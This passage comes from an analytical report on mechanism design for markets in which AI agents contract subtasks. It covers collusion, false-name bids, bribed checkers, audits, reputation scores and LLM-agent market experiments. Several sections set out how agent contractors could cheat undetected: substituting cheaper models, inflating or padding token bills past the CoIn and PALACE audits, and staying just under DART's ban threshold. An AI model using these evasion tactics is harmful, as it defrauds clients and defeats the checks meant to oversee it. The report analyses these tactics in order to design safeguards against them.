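The sum in brackets equals $1/(1-\delta)$, so the condition becomes $\delta \geq 1/2$, which means next round's profit has to count at least half as much as this round's. The size of the profit cancels out, so a more valuable job doesn't make the deal harder to keep.

The \$20 and \$30 contractors face the same condition if they split their \$20 gain equally. The \$30 contractor can earn \$10 in every round by staying out, or about \$20 once by undercutting its partner. The \$20 contractor can refuse to pay in one round, but it then loses its \$10 share in every later round.

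As more contractors split the profit equally, each gets a smaller share and has more to gain by taking it all. With $n$ contractors, the threshold rises to $1 - 1/n$, which is two-thirds for three contractors and 90% for ten. Unequal shares also make collusion harder to sustain. If two contractors split the profit 80 to 20, the one with the smaller share will keep to the deal only if its weight on the next round is at least 80%.

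Frequent dealing raises this weight, because the next round's profit arrives sooner. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the formula allows up to 11 contractors to sustain a ring if they deal once a year, and more than 3,800 if they deal once a day. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop contractors that bid every few minutes from colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues point out, however, that large groups find it harder to agree on a price and on shares, especially without talking. The weight also depends on how likely the contractors are to meet again. If a contractor sees only a 40% chance of meeting the same rivals again, its weight can't exceed 0.4, and even a ring of two will fail.

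Visible past prices help a ring catch cheats. If a contractor can undercut its partner for $k$ rounds before the partner finds out, the condition becomes $\delta^k \geq 1/2$. With a ten-round delay, the weight $\delta$ must be at least 93%. A marketplace that publishes every winning bid cuts the delay to one round.

Easy entry makes collusion harder because high prices attract newcomers, and a ring member has less to lose by cheating if newcomers will soon end the profits anyway. If members would otherwise give next round's profits a weight of 0.95 relative to this round's, a ring of two fails when the chance that newcomers end its profits is more than about 47% in each round. Newcomers are unlikely to arrive that quickly when rounds are minutes apart.

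A cheat can also come back under a new name. Suppose the price war lasts one round and the other contractor then accepts the cheat's new account as a new partner. The cheat gains half of $\pi$ by undercutting and loses half of $\pi$ a round later, so cheating pays for anyone who values the next round even slightly less than this one. If the war lasts two rounds, cheating pays only for a contractor that values each round at less than about 62% of the one before. A ring in a market with cheap accounts therefore needs long price wars, or a waiting period before it shares profits with a newcomer. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), who surveyed research on real cartels, report that sophisticated cartels monitor their members and try to raise barriers to entry.

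Contractors don't need to talk to collude in this way; each only has to expect that undercutting will bring retaliation. The condition shows when high prices can last, but Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting whether a given industry will settle on them. In Agranov and Yariv's experiments, repeated auctions generally produced less collusion than single auctions in which bidders could talk and pay one another.

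### One contractor under several names

A party that runs Sybil identities can collude with itself. This doesn't help in a second-price auction for a single job, because the party's extra bids can't raise the price above its closest real rival's bid. But it can help when a client buys several subtasks at once.

Suppose a client needs two subtasks that are useful only together. X can do both for \$10, and Y, which bids only for the pair, can do them for \$12. Without X, the client would have to hire Y, so the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule pays X \$12.

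Now X opens two accounts, X1 and X2, and each bids \$5 for one subtask. Without X1, the client would again have to hire Y for \$12. With X1, the rest of the job costs only \$5, which is X2's bid. The client therefore pays X1 the difference, \$7. It pays X2 \$7 for the same reason, so X collects \$14 in total.

X can earn even more by lowering both bids, because a lower bid from one account raises the payment to the other. If both accounts bid \$0, each receives \$12, and the client pays \$24 for a job that Y would have done for \$12. X could profit even if the job cost it \$20, so the fraud can also take work from a cheaper rival.

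*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002) describes the same trick for a buyer, who pays 12 for two goods under one name and 10 under two. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara prove that, when several goods are for sale, no rule can both make honest bidding under a single name the best strategy and always give the goods to those who value them most. The standard rule is safe if each additional bidder adds less value the more bidders there already are, which is true if the items can replace one another. It isn't true in the example, where neither X1 nor X2 adds anything without the other.

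The client could ask for bids only on the whole job, which would bring X's payment back to \$12. But it would miss the saving if two specialists could do the subtasks for, say, \$3 and \$4. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a rule that resists false names. In simulations, the rule did better than always selling everything in one bundle, but it doesn't guarantee the best allocation.

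Protection against false names doesn't necessarily prevent collusion between separate buyers. In another example from Yokoo and colleagues, two buyers can't gain by using extra names, but both raise their profit from 2 to 10 if each pretends not to want the good that the other will get.

### Bribing the checker

If an independent checker judges the work, the contractor may pay it to lie. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models an employer that hires a supervisor to watch a worker. In a subtask market, these would be the client, the checker and the contractor. If the contractor can't secretly pay the checker, the client can pay the checker a fixed fee whatever the report says, so the checker has no reason to lie.

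Secret payments change this. In an example from Tirole, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the employer can see only that the pieces arrived. If the employer pays less when the engineer reports faults, the engineer and the worker gain by reporting none and splitting the extra pay. The employer then learns nothing from the reports, so it does better not to hire an engineer. An engineer may still be worth hiring if the employer later learns something about the quality of the pieces, because it can tie the engineer's pay to that.

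The general remedy is to pay the checker more for reporting a fault than the contractor could offer for silence. Suppose a contractor receives \$40 for work that passes and nothing for work that fails. It would pay up to \$40 for a false pass, so the checker's reward must be more than \$40. The reward costs the client little, because the client doesn't pay the contractor for the failed work. But the client should demand proof of the fault, such as a test the client can rerun. Otherwise the checker could fail good work to collect the reward, or threaten to do so unless the contractor pays.

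Stronger incentives for the contractor make it more expensive to protect the checker from bribery. Under the outcome rule in the previous section, contractor A received \$50 for a success and paid \$50 for a failure, so after a failure it would pay up to \$100 for a false report of success. Tirole concludes that the possibility of such deals greatly restricts which incentive schemes can work.

A contractor can also bribe the checker not to check. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this form of collusion to Tirole's model. Suppose 10% of the contractor's jobs have faults, the contractor doesn't know which ones, and each check costs the checker \$1. If the contractor loses \$40 in pay for each fault reported and the checker gets a \$42 reward, a check earns the checker \$3.20 on average and costs the contractor \$4.00. A bribe of \$3.50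 would leave both better off. To prevent it, the client would have to raise the reward above \$50, which is \$10 more than the contractor's lost pay. That \$10 is the cost of a check divided by the chance of finding a fault, so this kind of bribery matters less when checks are cheap and likely to find a fault.

No reward helps if one party runs both the contractor and the checker. That party can pass its own bad work and keep the \$40. If the reward is \$50, it can earn even more by failing the work. The client can reduce this risk by drawing the checker at random from a large pool. The client can also change checkers often, since Tirole argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, but a new checker knows less about the work.

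### What the remedies cost an honest market

Klemperer (2002) lists collusion and attempts to deter newcomers among the most important concerns in auction design. Measures against them also affect markets where nobody is colluding.

With sealed first-price bids, contractors no longer do best by bidding their true cost, and they have to guess what their rivals will bid. If a contractor whose cost is \$20 expects weak competition and bids \$38, while one whose cost is \$30 bids \$35, the job goes to the higher-cost contractor and costs \$10 more to do.

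A client can also set a price ceiling below what the job is worth to it, the equivalent of a seller's reserve price. Graham and Marshall show that a seller's best reserve price rises with the size of the ring, so for a client the best ceiling falls. Suppose that a job is worth \$100 to the client and that each of three contractors is equally likely to have any cost from \$0 to \$100. Under the second-price rule, the best ceiling is \$50 if the contractors compete and about \$37 if all three collude. The client's average profit is then:

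| | Contractors compete | All three collude |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of \$50 | \$53.13 | \$43.75 |
| Ceiling of \$37 | \$51.38 | \$47.25 |

A client that wrongly suspects a ring and lowers the ceiling to \$37 loses \$1.75 on average. The honest contractors lose more, about \$5.38 between them, because the chance that nobody takes the job rises from 12.5% to 25%. For a client choosing between these two ceilings, the lower one is worthwhile only if the client thinks the chance of a ring is above one in three.

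The stricter limit can even leave the ring's members worse off than if they had competed under the looser one. Graham and Marshall find that this happens when the ring includes every bidder, there are fewer than five bidders, and each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. The stricter limit still doesn't reliably prevent the ring, because once it is in place each bidder gains by joining.

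Hiding the bids and the bidders' names from other contractors makes it harder for a ring to catch a member who breaks its agreement. But it also lets the client cheat. In the second-price example, the client could invent a rival bid of \$21 and pay the \$20 contractor \$21 instead of \$30. Graham and Marshall report that auctioneers do invent bids to fight rings, and an honest bidder can't tell whether an invented bid has lowered its own payment. If the names are hidden from the client too, it can't use reputation scores.

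New bidders can weaken a ring by competing with it, although the ring may invite the strong ones to join. The client also doesn't know how skilled new bidders are, and ten new accounts may belong to one company. An entry fee or a bond makes extra accounts more expensive, but it also keeps out some honest newcomers that would have competed with the ring.

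## Audits, bonds and reputation

If a client pays by the outcome, somebody has to judge every job. The client can avoid most of that work by auditing a random sample of jobs and punishing the contractors it catches cheating. An audit is a costly check of the delivered work, or of how the contractor produced it. Suppose a job pays \$10, and the contractor can do it honestly with a strong model for \$6 or secretly run a cheap model for \$1 and save \$5. If an audit exposes the cheap model, the contractor loses its payment and its bond, which is money it deposited before starting.

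An honest contractor earns $w - 6$, where $w$ is the payment. A cheat earns $w - 1 - a(w + b)$ on average, where $a$ is the chance of an audit and $b$ is the bond. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if

$$a(w + b) \geq s$$

where $s$ is the cost that cheating saves, here \$5. Without a bond, the client has to audit half of all jobs. With a bond of \$40, it needs to audit only one in ten. If an audit costs \$6 because it repeats the job with the strong model, the bond cuts the cost of auditing from \$3.00 to \$0.60 per job.

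A bond also gets around limited liability, because the client collects the fine in advance. Locking up \$40 for a day costs the contractor about a cent at an interest rate of 10% a year. But a contractor that runs 1,000 jobs at once has to lock up \$40,000, which favours large companies.

The client has to keep auditing even after contractors become honest and every audit comes back clean. Stopping would save it money, but cheating would then become profitable again. The bond also gives the client more reason to lie. If the client keeps what the contractor forfeits, a false accusation gains it \$50 instead of \$10. Both problems are smaller if the marketplace picks the audits at random and an independent auditor does them, although a contractor may then try to bribe the auditor.

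### When audits make mistakes

Suppose an audit catches a cheat with probability $d$ and wrongly flags an honest contractor with probability $f$. The condition becomes

$$a(d - f)(w + b) \geq s$$

When audits miss some cheating, the client has to audit more jobs to deter it. If audits catch 80% of cheats and never flag honest work, the client with the \$40 bond has to audit 12.5% of jobs instead of 10%. Without a bond, audits that catch fewer than half of all cheats can't deter cheating even if the client audits every job.

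False alarms hurt honest contractors. If 5% of audits of honest work end in a false alarm, the audit rate rises to 13.3%, and an honest contractor loses \$50 on one job in 150. That averages about \$0.33 per job, out of a profit of \$4. A smaller bond doesn't reduce this average, because the client then has to audit more often. With no bond, the contractor loses \$10 on one job in 30, which also averages about \$0.33 per job. But a large bond makes each loss bigger, and a small contractor may not survive losing the profit from a dozen jobs at once.

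These numbers become much worse if the auditor can judge only the finished work. If the strong model's work fails inspection 10% of the time and the cheap model's 15%, then $d - f$ is only 0.05, and the client needs a bond of \$90 even if it audits every job. An honest contractor would lose \$10 per job to false alarms, and the client would have to pay it more to keep it in the market. To deter contractors from substituting one fairly good model for another, the auditor has to find out which model ran.

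### Giving the same job to two contractors

A client that can't judge an answer can buy it from two contractors and compare the results. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed contracts for this case. The contractors are cloud-computing companies, and the contracts are blockchain programs that hold the contractors' bonds and pay them out automatically. If the answers match, the client pays both contractors. If they differ, a trusted third party redoes the task, and a contractor that sent a wrong answer forfeits its bond. If only one contractor cheated, the honest one receives the forfeited bond as a bonus, minus the third party's fee.

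The two contractors might agree to send the same invented answer. Suppose each is paid \$10 for work that costs \$6, the bond is \$40 and the third party charges \$25. Dong and colleagues assume that inventing an answer costs nothing. One contractor's profit is then:

| | Partner is honest | Partner sends the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | \$4 | \$19 |
| Sends the agreed false answer | −\$40 | \$10 |

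Doing the work pays better in both columns, so neither contractor can trust the other to keep the deal. This holds whenever the bond exceeds the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, here \$31.

But the contractors can also write a contract with each other. The one that proposes the fraud offers its partner a bribe of, say, \$2, and each deposits \$60. Whichever breaks the deal loses its deposit to the other. If both keep the deal, the proposer makes \$8 and the partner \$12, compared with \$4 each for honest work. A partner that did the work instead would gain \$19 from the client's contract but lose its \$60. Dong and colleagues prove that colluding is the rational choice for both under this contract if the deposits are large enough (more than \$57 in this example).

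The client could offer a bigger bonus for honesty, but the contractors could answer with bigger deposits, and so on without end. Dong and colleagues therefore have the client reward a contractor that reports the deal while appearing to keep it:

1. The leader signs the collusion contract and pays in its money.
2. Before signing, the partner reports the deal to the client. It deposits \$25, which it will lose if nobody turns out to have cheated. The client deposits \$65 as the promised reward.
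3. The partner signs the collusion contract and sends the agreed false answer, so it keeps both its \$60 and the bribe. It also does the work and gives the client the right answer separately.
4. The client calls the third party, which finds that both of the official answers are false. Both contractors forfeit their \$40 bonds. The partner gets back its \$25 and collects the \$65.

The partner ends up with \$21, compared with \$12 if it had stayed loyal, and the leader loses \$42. Net of the forfeited bonds, the client has spent \$10 and has a correct answer. Only the first contractor to report gets the reward. Since any leader can expect its partner to report it, no rational contractor proposes the fraud, and the third party never has to act.

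### Why two answers may match and be wrong

The scheme depends on the contractors being rivals. If one party secretly owns both accounts, it can send the same invented answer twice and collect \$20 without doing the work, with no partner to betray it. The client in this model would never notice, because it calls the third party only when the answers differ or someone reports a deal. To deter the owner, the client would have to check about 12% of matching answers, the same rate it would need for a single contractor with the same bond. Hiring one contractor and auditing it at that rate costs \$13 per job, against \$20 for two contractors. However, duplication can expose one contractor's mistake on any job, while audits skip most jobs.

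Dong and colleagues also assume that the task has one right answer, which the third party can reproduce exactly. That suits a calculation or extracting a date from a document, but two honest summaries of the same contract clause will differ in wording, so somebody would have to judge whether they agree. The scheme also punishes honest mistakes as if they were fraud. With the numbers above, contractors that do all the work but get about 11% of jobs wrong would lose money on average, if their mistakes are independent and never match.

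LLM contractors' mistakes often aren't independent, which makes buying the same answer from two of them a weaker check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found substantially more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. Suppose that each of two contractors gets 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they agree on a wrong answer for about 0.3% of questions. If both run the same model in the same way, that figure approaches 10%, and comparing their answers catches almost no errors.

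### Paying reports for matching other reports

Peer prediction pays each participant according to how its report compares with the reports of others, so it can be used even when nobody ever learns the truth. A marketplace could use it to pay agents that review delivered work.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents label pictures as cats or tigers. The two animals are equally common, each agent sees correctly 90% of the time, and looking at a picture costs 0.1. An agent receives 1 if the labels match and pays 1 if they don't. If the other agent is honest, an honest agent's label matches 82% of the time, so it earns 0.54 after the cost of looking. An agent that guesses without looking earns 0 on average, and one that looks and reports the opposite loses 0.74.

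This rule fails if one answer is much more common. Suppose reviewers are just as accurate but 90% of delivered work is good. An honest reviewer then reports a pass 82% of the time. A lazy one that always reports a pass earns 0.64 without reading anything, while an honest one nets 0.54 after the cost of reviewing. The client can fix this by paying more for agreement on the rare answer. For example, each reviewer could earn 0.18 when both report a pass and 0.82 when both report a failure. When they disagree, the one reporting a pass would lose 0.82 and the one reporting a failure would lose 0.18. A lazy reviewer then earns nothing on average, and an honest one earns slightly more than the review costs it.

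To set such amounts, the client must know how common each report is and how closely the reports track one another. In Han and colleagues' method, the client estimates both from the reports it receives. During a warm-up phase, it buys the true answers from an outside expert and pays agents for matching them. It then switches to peer comparison and adds a margin to the payments so that honesty stays profitable even if its estimates are somewhat off. It reduces this margin as it collects more reports. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, and Han and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

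The warm-up is expensive. In the paper's simulation of three labellers and a million tasks, it took around 100,000 tasks, each with an expert answer that cost ten times as much as a labeller's effort. Honesty remained the most profitable strategy in all 1,000 runs. However, the simulation used no LLMs, and its labellers were always honest. The test only calculated whether they could have gained by changing strategy.

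The guarantee also holds only for an agent whose peers are honest and see the task independently. Agents that run the same model break the second condition. Suppose two labellers skip looking carefully and submit the same model's quick guess. Their reports always match, so each earns 1 instead of 0.54 without communicating, even if the guess is wrong. Han and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison agent at random to prevent collusion, but this helps little if most agents in the market run the same model.

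Free-text answers need a different comparison because two honest answers rarely match word for word. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores an answer by how much it improves a judge model's predictions of the other answers. An agent still scores well if its peers share its mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs can judge one another usefully when they have nothing to gain. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents rated one another's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the agents' self-ratings. The agents may have seen the benchmark before, which would make them look like better judges than they are. The correlation also measures how well the ratings rank the 12 agents overall, so it can be high even if the agents agree on wrong answers to many questions.

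### How a reputation rises and falls

A good reputation works like a bond that the contractor has built out of past work, because it loses future income when its reputation score falls. How much it loses depends on the formula. AI-Work, the simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, uses one that gradually forgets old jobs. After each job, which receives a performance score $y$ between 0 and 1, the market updates two running totals and computes the score $R$:

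$$g' = \lambda g + y, \qquad h' = \lambda h + (1 - y), \qquad R = \frac{g' + Wm}{g' + h' + W}$$

Here $g$ is the accumulated evidence of good work and $h$ is the accumulated evidence of bad work. The forgetting factor $\lambda$ shrinks both before each update. The base rate $m$ is a newcomer's score, and the prior weight $W$ is how many jobs' worth of evidence that score counts for. One of the paper's simulations used $\lambda = 0.85$ and $W = 1$. AI-Work takes the base rate from the whole community of agents, but we assume here that it is 0.5.

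Twenty perfect jobs bring $g$ to about 6.41 and the score to 0.93. Even a thousand would leave the score below 0.94, because the formula discounts old jobs about as fast as it adds new ones. If the contractor fails totally on the next five jobs after those twenty, its score drops to 0.80, 0.69, 0.59, 0.51 and then 0.44. A new account starts at 0.5, so after the fifth failure the contractor can improve its score by opening one.

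The agent may gain by switching to a new account well before that. After two failures, the old account still scores 0.69, but one good job would raise it only to 0.72. The same job would raise a new account from 0.5 to 0.75, because a new account has almost no history. With a prior weight of 5, one good job would bring the new account to only 0.58 and the old one to 0.65, but honest newcomers would be slowed just as much.

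An entry fee makes switching names more expensive. Under AI-Work's default rule for choosing contractors, a contractor with reputation $R$ can charge in proportion to $R^{1.5}$ and remain equally attractive. Suppose the contractor with a score of 0.93 can charge \$10. After five failures it can charge \$3.27, or \$3.93 under a new name. If it does good work from then on, the new name brings in about \$23 more than the old one over the next ten jobs, so a smaller fee wouldn't stop it from switching. But an honest newcomer whose work costs \$6 per job would also need ten jobs to earn back a \$23 fee.

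A refundable bond is easier on honest newcomers, who lose only the interest. It deters contractors from switching accounts only if they forfeit the bond when they fail, or if the marketplace holds it long after they leave. If a contractor can withdraw the bond from its old account at once and deposit it for the new one, switching is free again.

Even a reputation that nobody can abandon does little against cheating that clients don't notice. Some subtasks are credence goods, services whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. A contractor that switches to a cheap model may lower its average rating only from 0.90 to 0.85. Under the formula its score falls from about 0.85 to 0.80, and it has to cut a \$10 price by about \$0.76, but it saves \$5 on each job. The saving would exceed the lost income until its average rating dropped to roughly 0.54.

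### What the tests of DART show

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, September 2026) proposes a newer reputation system that tries to catch cheats faster. After each job, the system combines success, quality as judged by GPT-4o, a check of the result, the match between the agent's skills and the job, and punctuality. It then subtracts penalties for the agent's lifetime failure rate and for suspicious behaviour in its last few jobs. It permanently bars any agent whose suspicion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.65 or more over its last five jobs.

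The main test added three scripted attackers to 19 honest agents. The attackers behaved well for 29 rounds and then began to ruin their work. DART took 2 rounds to bar the attacker that ruined every job, 11 to bar the one that ruined 70% of its jobs, and 20 to bar the one that ruined 60%. It barred no honest agents. The share of successful tasks fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% afterwards.

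An attacker that knew the rule could probably have stayed in. If it ruined exactly three jobs in every five and its good jobs looked normal, its average suspicion would be about 0.61 even with the maximum score of 1 for each ruined job. The attacker that ruined 60% of its jobs followed no fixed pattern, so at some point it had enough bad jobs close together to cross the threshold. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers that adapt to the threshold. A lower threshold can also bar many honest agents. In a separate simulation, a threshold of 0.35 detected attackers in 7.3 rounds on average but barred 13.2% of honest agents.

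The ban stopped the three attackers, while reputation itself seems to have done little to limit the jobs they received. DART assigns jobs at random, with better odds for agents with higher suitability scores, but its formula keeps those odds close together. With equal weights on the formula's three components and a perfect skill match, an agent with a reputation of zero still gets about 77% as many jobs as an equally busy agent with a reputation of 0.8. In the first 50 rounds, the attackers received 12.4% of the tasks, close to the 13.6% they would have received if DART had ignored reputation.

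In a test without attackers, the full system completed 93.3% of tasks, compared with 89.1% when it matched agents to jobs by skill alone. Results varied by about two percentage points across the five runs of each version, so the 4.2-point gain is probably real. Adding only reputation raised the rate by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

DART checked every delivered result in the attack test. A client that can check every result can refuse to pay for bad work, so it needs a reputation system mostly to avoid wasting time. The tests don't show how DART would perform where checks are expensive or unreliable, which is where clients would depend on reputation most. The tests also didn't include a barred agent trying to return under a new name.

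Kumal and colleagues list DART as fully incentive compatible and the earlier marketplace of Qi and colleagues as only partly so, but they don't prove that honesty is an agent's best strategy. They also describe their reward formula as rewarding efficient token use, but as written it mistakenly adds a bonus for each token the agent uses.

### Detecting a cheaper model

A reputation score can't deter model substitution if nobody detects it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why detection is hard for an outsider, who can't see the model's weights (its internal numbers) or the machines that run it. A dishonest provider can serve a compressed version of the right model, which behaves almost identically, or substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. It can also try to recognise test questions and answer those with the real model. If that works, the chance of auditing a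 real job, as used in the audit condition, falls to zero.

Researchers have mostly studied companies that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. It warns that a reseller that passes a test may switch models later, so a client has to keep testing.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) describes a test that records a statistical fingerprint of each genuine model and then compares a reseller's answers with it. The benchmark covers 16 models and includes resellers that mix the genuine model with a cheaper one. For these resellers, the test tries to estimate the share of substituted answers. Mixing makes detection harder because most of the answers are genuine. If a reseller substitutes one answer in ten at random, a batch of 20 test questions has a 12% chance of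 getting only genuine answers.

A contractor in a subtask market would be harder to test than a reseller, which is supposed to pass on the model's answer unchanged. The contractor adds its own instructions, retrieves documents and edits the result, all of which can alter the fingerprint. It may also never have promised a particular model, in which case a tester has nothing to compare its answers with.

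### Inflated token bills

Charging by the token creates another opportunity for fraud, because the seller counts the tokens. The same text can be produced from different sequences of tokens, so a provider can report that its model used more, shorter tokens than it did. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) tested a simple method that splits tokens while keeping the sequence plausible. With one small Llama model, the method added up to 11.2% to the bill in the most favourable of the three reported settings and 0.28% in the least favourable.

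An auditor can catch this kind of misreporting. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose that a trusted third party query the provider repeatedly and update its evidence after each answer. Their method is certain to detect misreporting eventually. In experiments it needed fewer than about 70 answers and kept the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5%. An auditor working for a whole marketplace could easily collect 70 answers, but most clients will never buy that many from one small contractor. The contractor could also change its name after being accused.

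Hidden text is a bigger problem, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the provider may bill for all of it while showing the client only a summary. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes providers that report a false token count from those that pad the reasoning with useless text. An accurate count may not expose padding, because the model did produce the extra tokens.

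Researchers have proposed ways to audit hidden reasoning without revealing it, but *Token Inflation* (2026) shows how to defeat two of them. One method, CoIn, accepted reused or fabricated reasoning, which let a provider inflate its reasoning token count by 1,469% on average without detection. The other, PALACE, estimates how many reasoning tokens an answer should have needed, and a provider can raise that estimate by rewriting the answer or tampering with the estimator's training data. Both methods rely on evidence that the audited provider supplies. A client can avoid the problem by paying a fixed price per job, but the contractor then keeps whatever it saves by running a cheaper model.

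### What a proof of computation can certify

Cryptography can in principle prove which model ran. The contractor returns its answer with a mathematical proof that a particular program produced it from a particular input, and the client can check the proof without repeating the work. Dong and colleagues rejected this approach in 2017 because producing such a proof typically took between a thousand and a billion times as much computation as running the program itself. That estimate predates today's LLMs and may not reflect the current overhead.

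Trusted hardware offers a different kind of evidence. A special processor runs the program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. The client has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the signature is worthless if someone has broken into the protected area or stolen the signing key.

Either method could make an audit for model substitution almost free of errors, which would bring the required audit rate back to one in ten in the example with the \$40 bond. But the client needs something to compare the evidence with, so if a model's weights are secret, its developer would have to publish a digital fingerprint of them. The proof also has to cover the whole job. If it covers only the final call to the model, the contractor can still save money by reading fewer documents or skipping its own checks.

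A valid proof also doesn't guarantee a good answer. If the promised model misreads an indemnification clause, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that the promised model produced the summary. The same is true if the contractor gave the model poor instructions or an outdated copy of the contract. A client could prevent the contractor's mistakes by specifying the exact program, instructions and documents, but it would then be paying for computing time rather than the contractor's expertise. If it leaves those choices to the contractor, it still has to judge the result.

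## Experiments with whole markets of agents

The payment rules, audits and reputation scores described so far mostly come from models in which each participant works out its best move, which LLM agents may not do. A rule that works in a model can also fail once agents have to find partners, set prices and judge work at the same time. Several research groups have therefore built small markets of LLM agents and changed one rule at a time.

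### Clients that judge the work themselves

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built the market that most resembles trade in subtasks. It has 25 agents, five from each of five model families (DeepSeek, GLM, Gemini, GPT and Claude). The five agents in a family have different specialities, such as data science or web work, and every agent acts as both client and contractor. The 234 tasks come from existing benchmarks, so a program can score each result. A round goes as follows:

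1. Each agent receives tasks from its owner and has to post them, because it can't do them itself.
2. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal.
3. The client picks a bid by its price, its proposal and the bidder's record.
4. The contractor chooses a model to do the work and pays for the computation.
5. The client inspects the result without seeing its score, and pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid.
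6. Both parties' records then show what share of the bid the client paid.

The price is the winner's own bid, as in a first-price auction. Every six rounds, a copy of the richest agent replaces the poorest. A run lasts 24 rounds.

Three runs produced 1,957 completed jobs, and clients paid for them like this:

| Score of the work | Jobs | Average payment, as a share of the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 718 | 59% |
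| 1–49% | 78 | 67% |
| 50–99% | 358 | 87% |
| 100% | 803 | 98% |

Clients usually recognised a complete success, but they paid for work that was less than half right almost as if it were entirely wrong. Among jobs that scored below half, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. This figure overstates the problem because few jobs fell between total failure and half marks, so quality varied little within the group. Across all jobs, quality explained 55% of the variation in payment.

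Liu and colleagues count any payment below 95% of the bid as a dispute, and about 42% of transactions ended in one. Most of these disputes look justified, since the published percentages imply that roughly 660 of about 820 disputed jobs scored below half. The other 160 or so were adequate, and made up 14% of all adequate jobs. Clients also made the opposite mistake, paying practically the full price for about one in six poor jobs.

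Clients could have cheated much more. In the market's profit formula, a client receives the full reward for a task regardless of the quality of the work, so underpaying harms only its record. A client that always paid the minimum would keep \$2 of every \$4 bid. In the experiment, clients paid 98% of the bid for perfect work, which suggests that these models mostly followed a norm of fair payment rather than the selfish strategy. How closely they followed it varied by model family, with GPT agents underpaying 2.0% of adequate work and GLM agents 16.7%.

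Contractors had only a weak reason to do good work. On a \$4 bid, a perfect result earned the contractor about \$3.92 on average and a worthless one about \$2.37. Suppose a stronger model raises the chance of a perfect result from 50% to 70%, and any other result is worthless. Using the stronger model then earns the contractor about \$0.31 more on average, so a contractor that doesn't care about its record will use it only if it adds less than that to its costs. If a perfect result is worth \$6.25 to the client's owner, the owner gains \$1.25 on average, about four times as much.

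The experiment provides less evidence about how careful contractors are. To save time, Liu and colleagues stored results and reused them whenever a contractor chose the same grade of model for the same task with the same match of skills, even if its instructions were different. As a result, choosing a better model could improve a contractor's work, but better planning often could not.

### What the agents gained by trading

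For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran agents that did all their own tasks. These agents scored 0.459 on average, compared with 0.545 in the market. The surplus per completed task (the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the cost of computation) was 1.58 times as high in the market.

The market probably did better because clients could pick a specialist, while an agent working alone had to do whatever arrived. But the experiment compared only compulsory trade with no trade. A real client can do the easy jobs itself and outsource the rest, as the client in COALESCE does, and that might beat both. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, so their result can't be used to decide which jobs are worth outsourcing.

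The first version of the paper, released in April 2026 as *When Agent Markets Arrive*, put the gain in wealth at 3.2 times, with \$166.0 per agent in the market and \$50.5 for agents working alone. But a client in the market received the full reward even for bad work, while an agent working alone received the reward multiplied by its score. The lone agents' scores averaged 0.459, so they lost more than half of their possible income. With full rewards, they would have ended with about \$109 or more, assuming their scores were no higher on the better-paid tasks. The scoring rule therefore accounts for at least half of the gap. The July revision leaves out the 3.2 figure and relies on the surplus, which treats both groups alike.

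Trade also spread wealth a little more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has everything, was 0.33 with the market and 0.42 without it.

### Telling agents who they are dealing with

In one variation, agents could see the model family of whoever they were trading with. This mainly led them to trade more with their own family, although operators might expect it to make agents more accountable. In the April version, the share of trades between families fell from 86% to 67% when agents could see this information. Random choice would give about 83%, since 20 of the 24 possible partners belonged to another family. Agents that couldn't see the family therefore chose partners almost as if it didn't matter. Showing it made trades within a family about twice as common as chance would predict.

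Average quality and wealth didn't improve, and they might have fallen if the experiment had assigned skills differently. Each family had one agent in every speciality, and contractors in every family used the same three Claude models to do the work, so an agent could hire within its family without giving up a better worker. In an open market, where one family might be much better at law and another at programming, the same favouritism would do more harm.

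Similar proposals from agents of the same family don't show that the agents were implicitly coordinating, though the April version also suggested they were. Copies of one model that read the same task description will tend to write similar proposals even if each ignores the others, and these agents couldn't see rival bids. Collusion also has to profit the participants at the client's expense, but DeepSeek agents' shared habit of bidding low saved clients money. Their median bid was \$2.50, while the medians for Claude and GPT agents were \$4 to \$5.

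A proper test would replace some of an agent's same-family rivals with agents from other families and see whether its bids fell. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, and the July revision drops the suggestion. Similar bids can still hurt a client without any coordination. If five copies of a model all estimate that \$5 is a fair price, a client that invites only those five will pay about \$5, even if the work costs \$1 to do. The client can protect itself by inviting bids from several model families.

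### Publishing prices and paying for performance

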